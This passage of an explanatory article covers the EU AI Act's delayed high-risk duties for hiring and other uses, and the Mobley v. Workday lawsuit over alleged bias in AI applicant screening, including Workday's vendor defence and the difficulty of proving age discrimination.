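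These duties don't apply yet. Most of them were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education and credit. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The EU attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

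Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The provision doesn't define a significant change, so it is unclear whether an employer would lose the exemption by rewriting a screener's prompt, even though a new prompt can change who gets an interview.

The amending regulation also allows organisations, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they need it to detect and correct bias. Without such data, an employer can test the model on invented pairs of applicants but can't compare results for its real applicants by group.

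### Mobley v. Workday

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Federal discrimination law mostly concerns how an employer's practices affect protected groups, whether or not a person made the final decision. *Mobley v. Workday*, a closely watched case on AI screening, began in federal court in California in 2023. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software, which many employers use to handle applications, discriminated by race, age and disability.

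Workday sells software and doesn't employ the recruiters, so the court first had to decide whether the law covered it. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. It accepted that Workday could plausibly be an agent of its customers, because they may have delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it. The court let the claims proceed without deciding whether they were true.

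In May 2025, the court allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which others could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this step as low. On June 22, 2026, the judge rejected Workday's attempt to remove claims under California law, and on July 6 the judge denied it permission for an immediate appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

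More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective, and the plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings from November 10, 2026, in which Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the collective. Workday says it is a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", because recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the collective.

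The first argument shows how a human decision-maker can become a legal defence for the maker of a tool, which is close to what Green feared, although he was writing about governments. The defence is strong if the recruiters read each application and often disagreed with the software, but if they never opened the applications it ranked low, the software effectively made the decision.

Workday's other arguments show how hard it is to prove an effect from rejections alone. The company says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data Workday had to hand over contain no ages. A paired test could provide the missing evidence by submitting the same work history to the software with different graduation dates.

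No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Judge Rita Lin will hear both of the company's motions on March 9, 2027.
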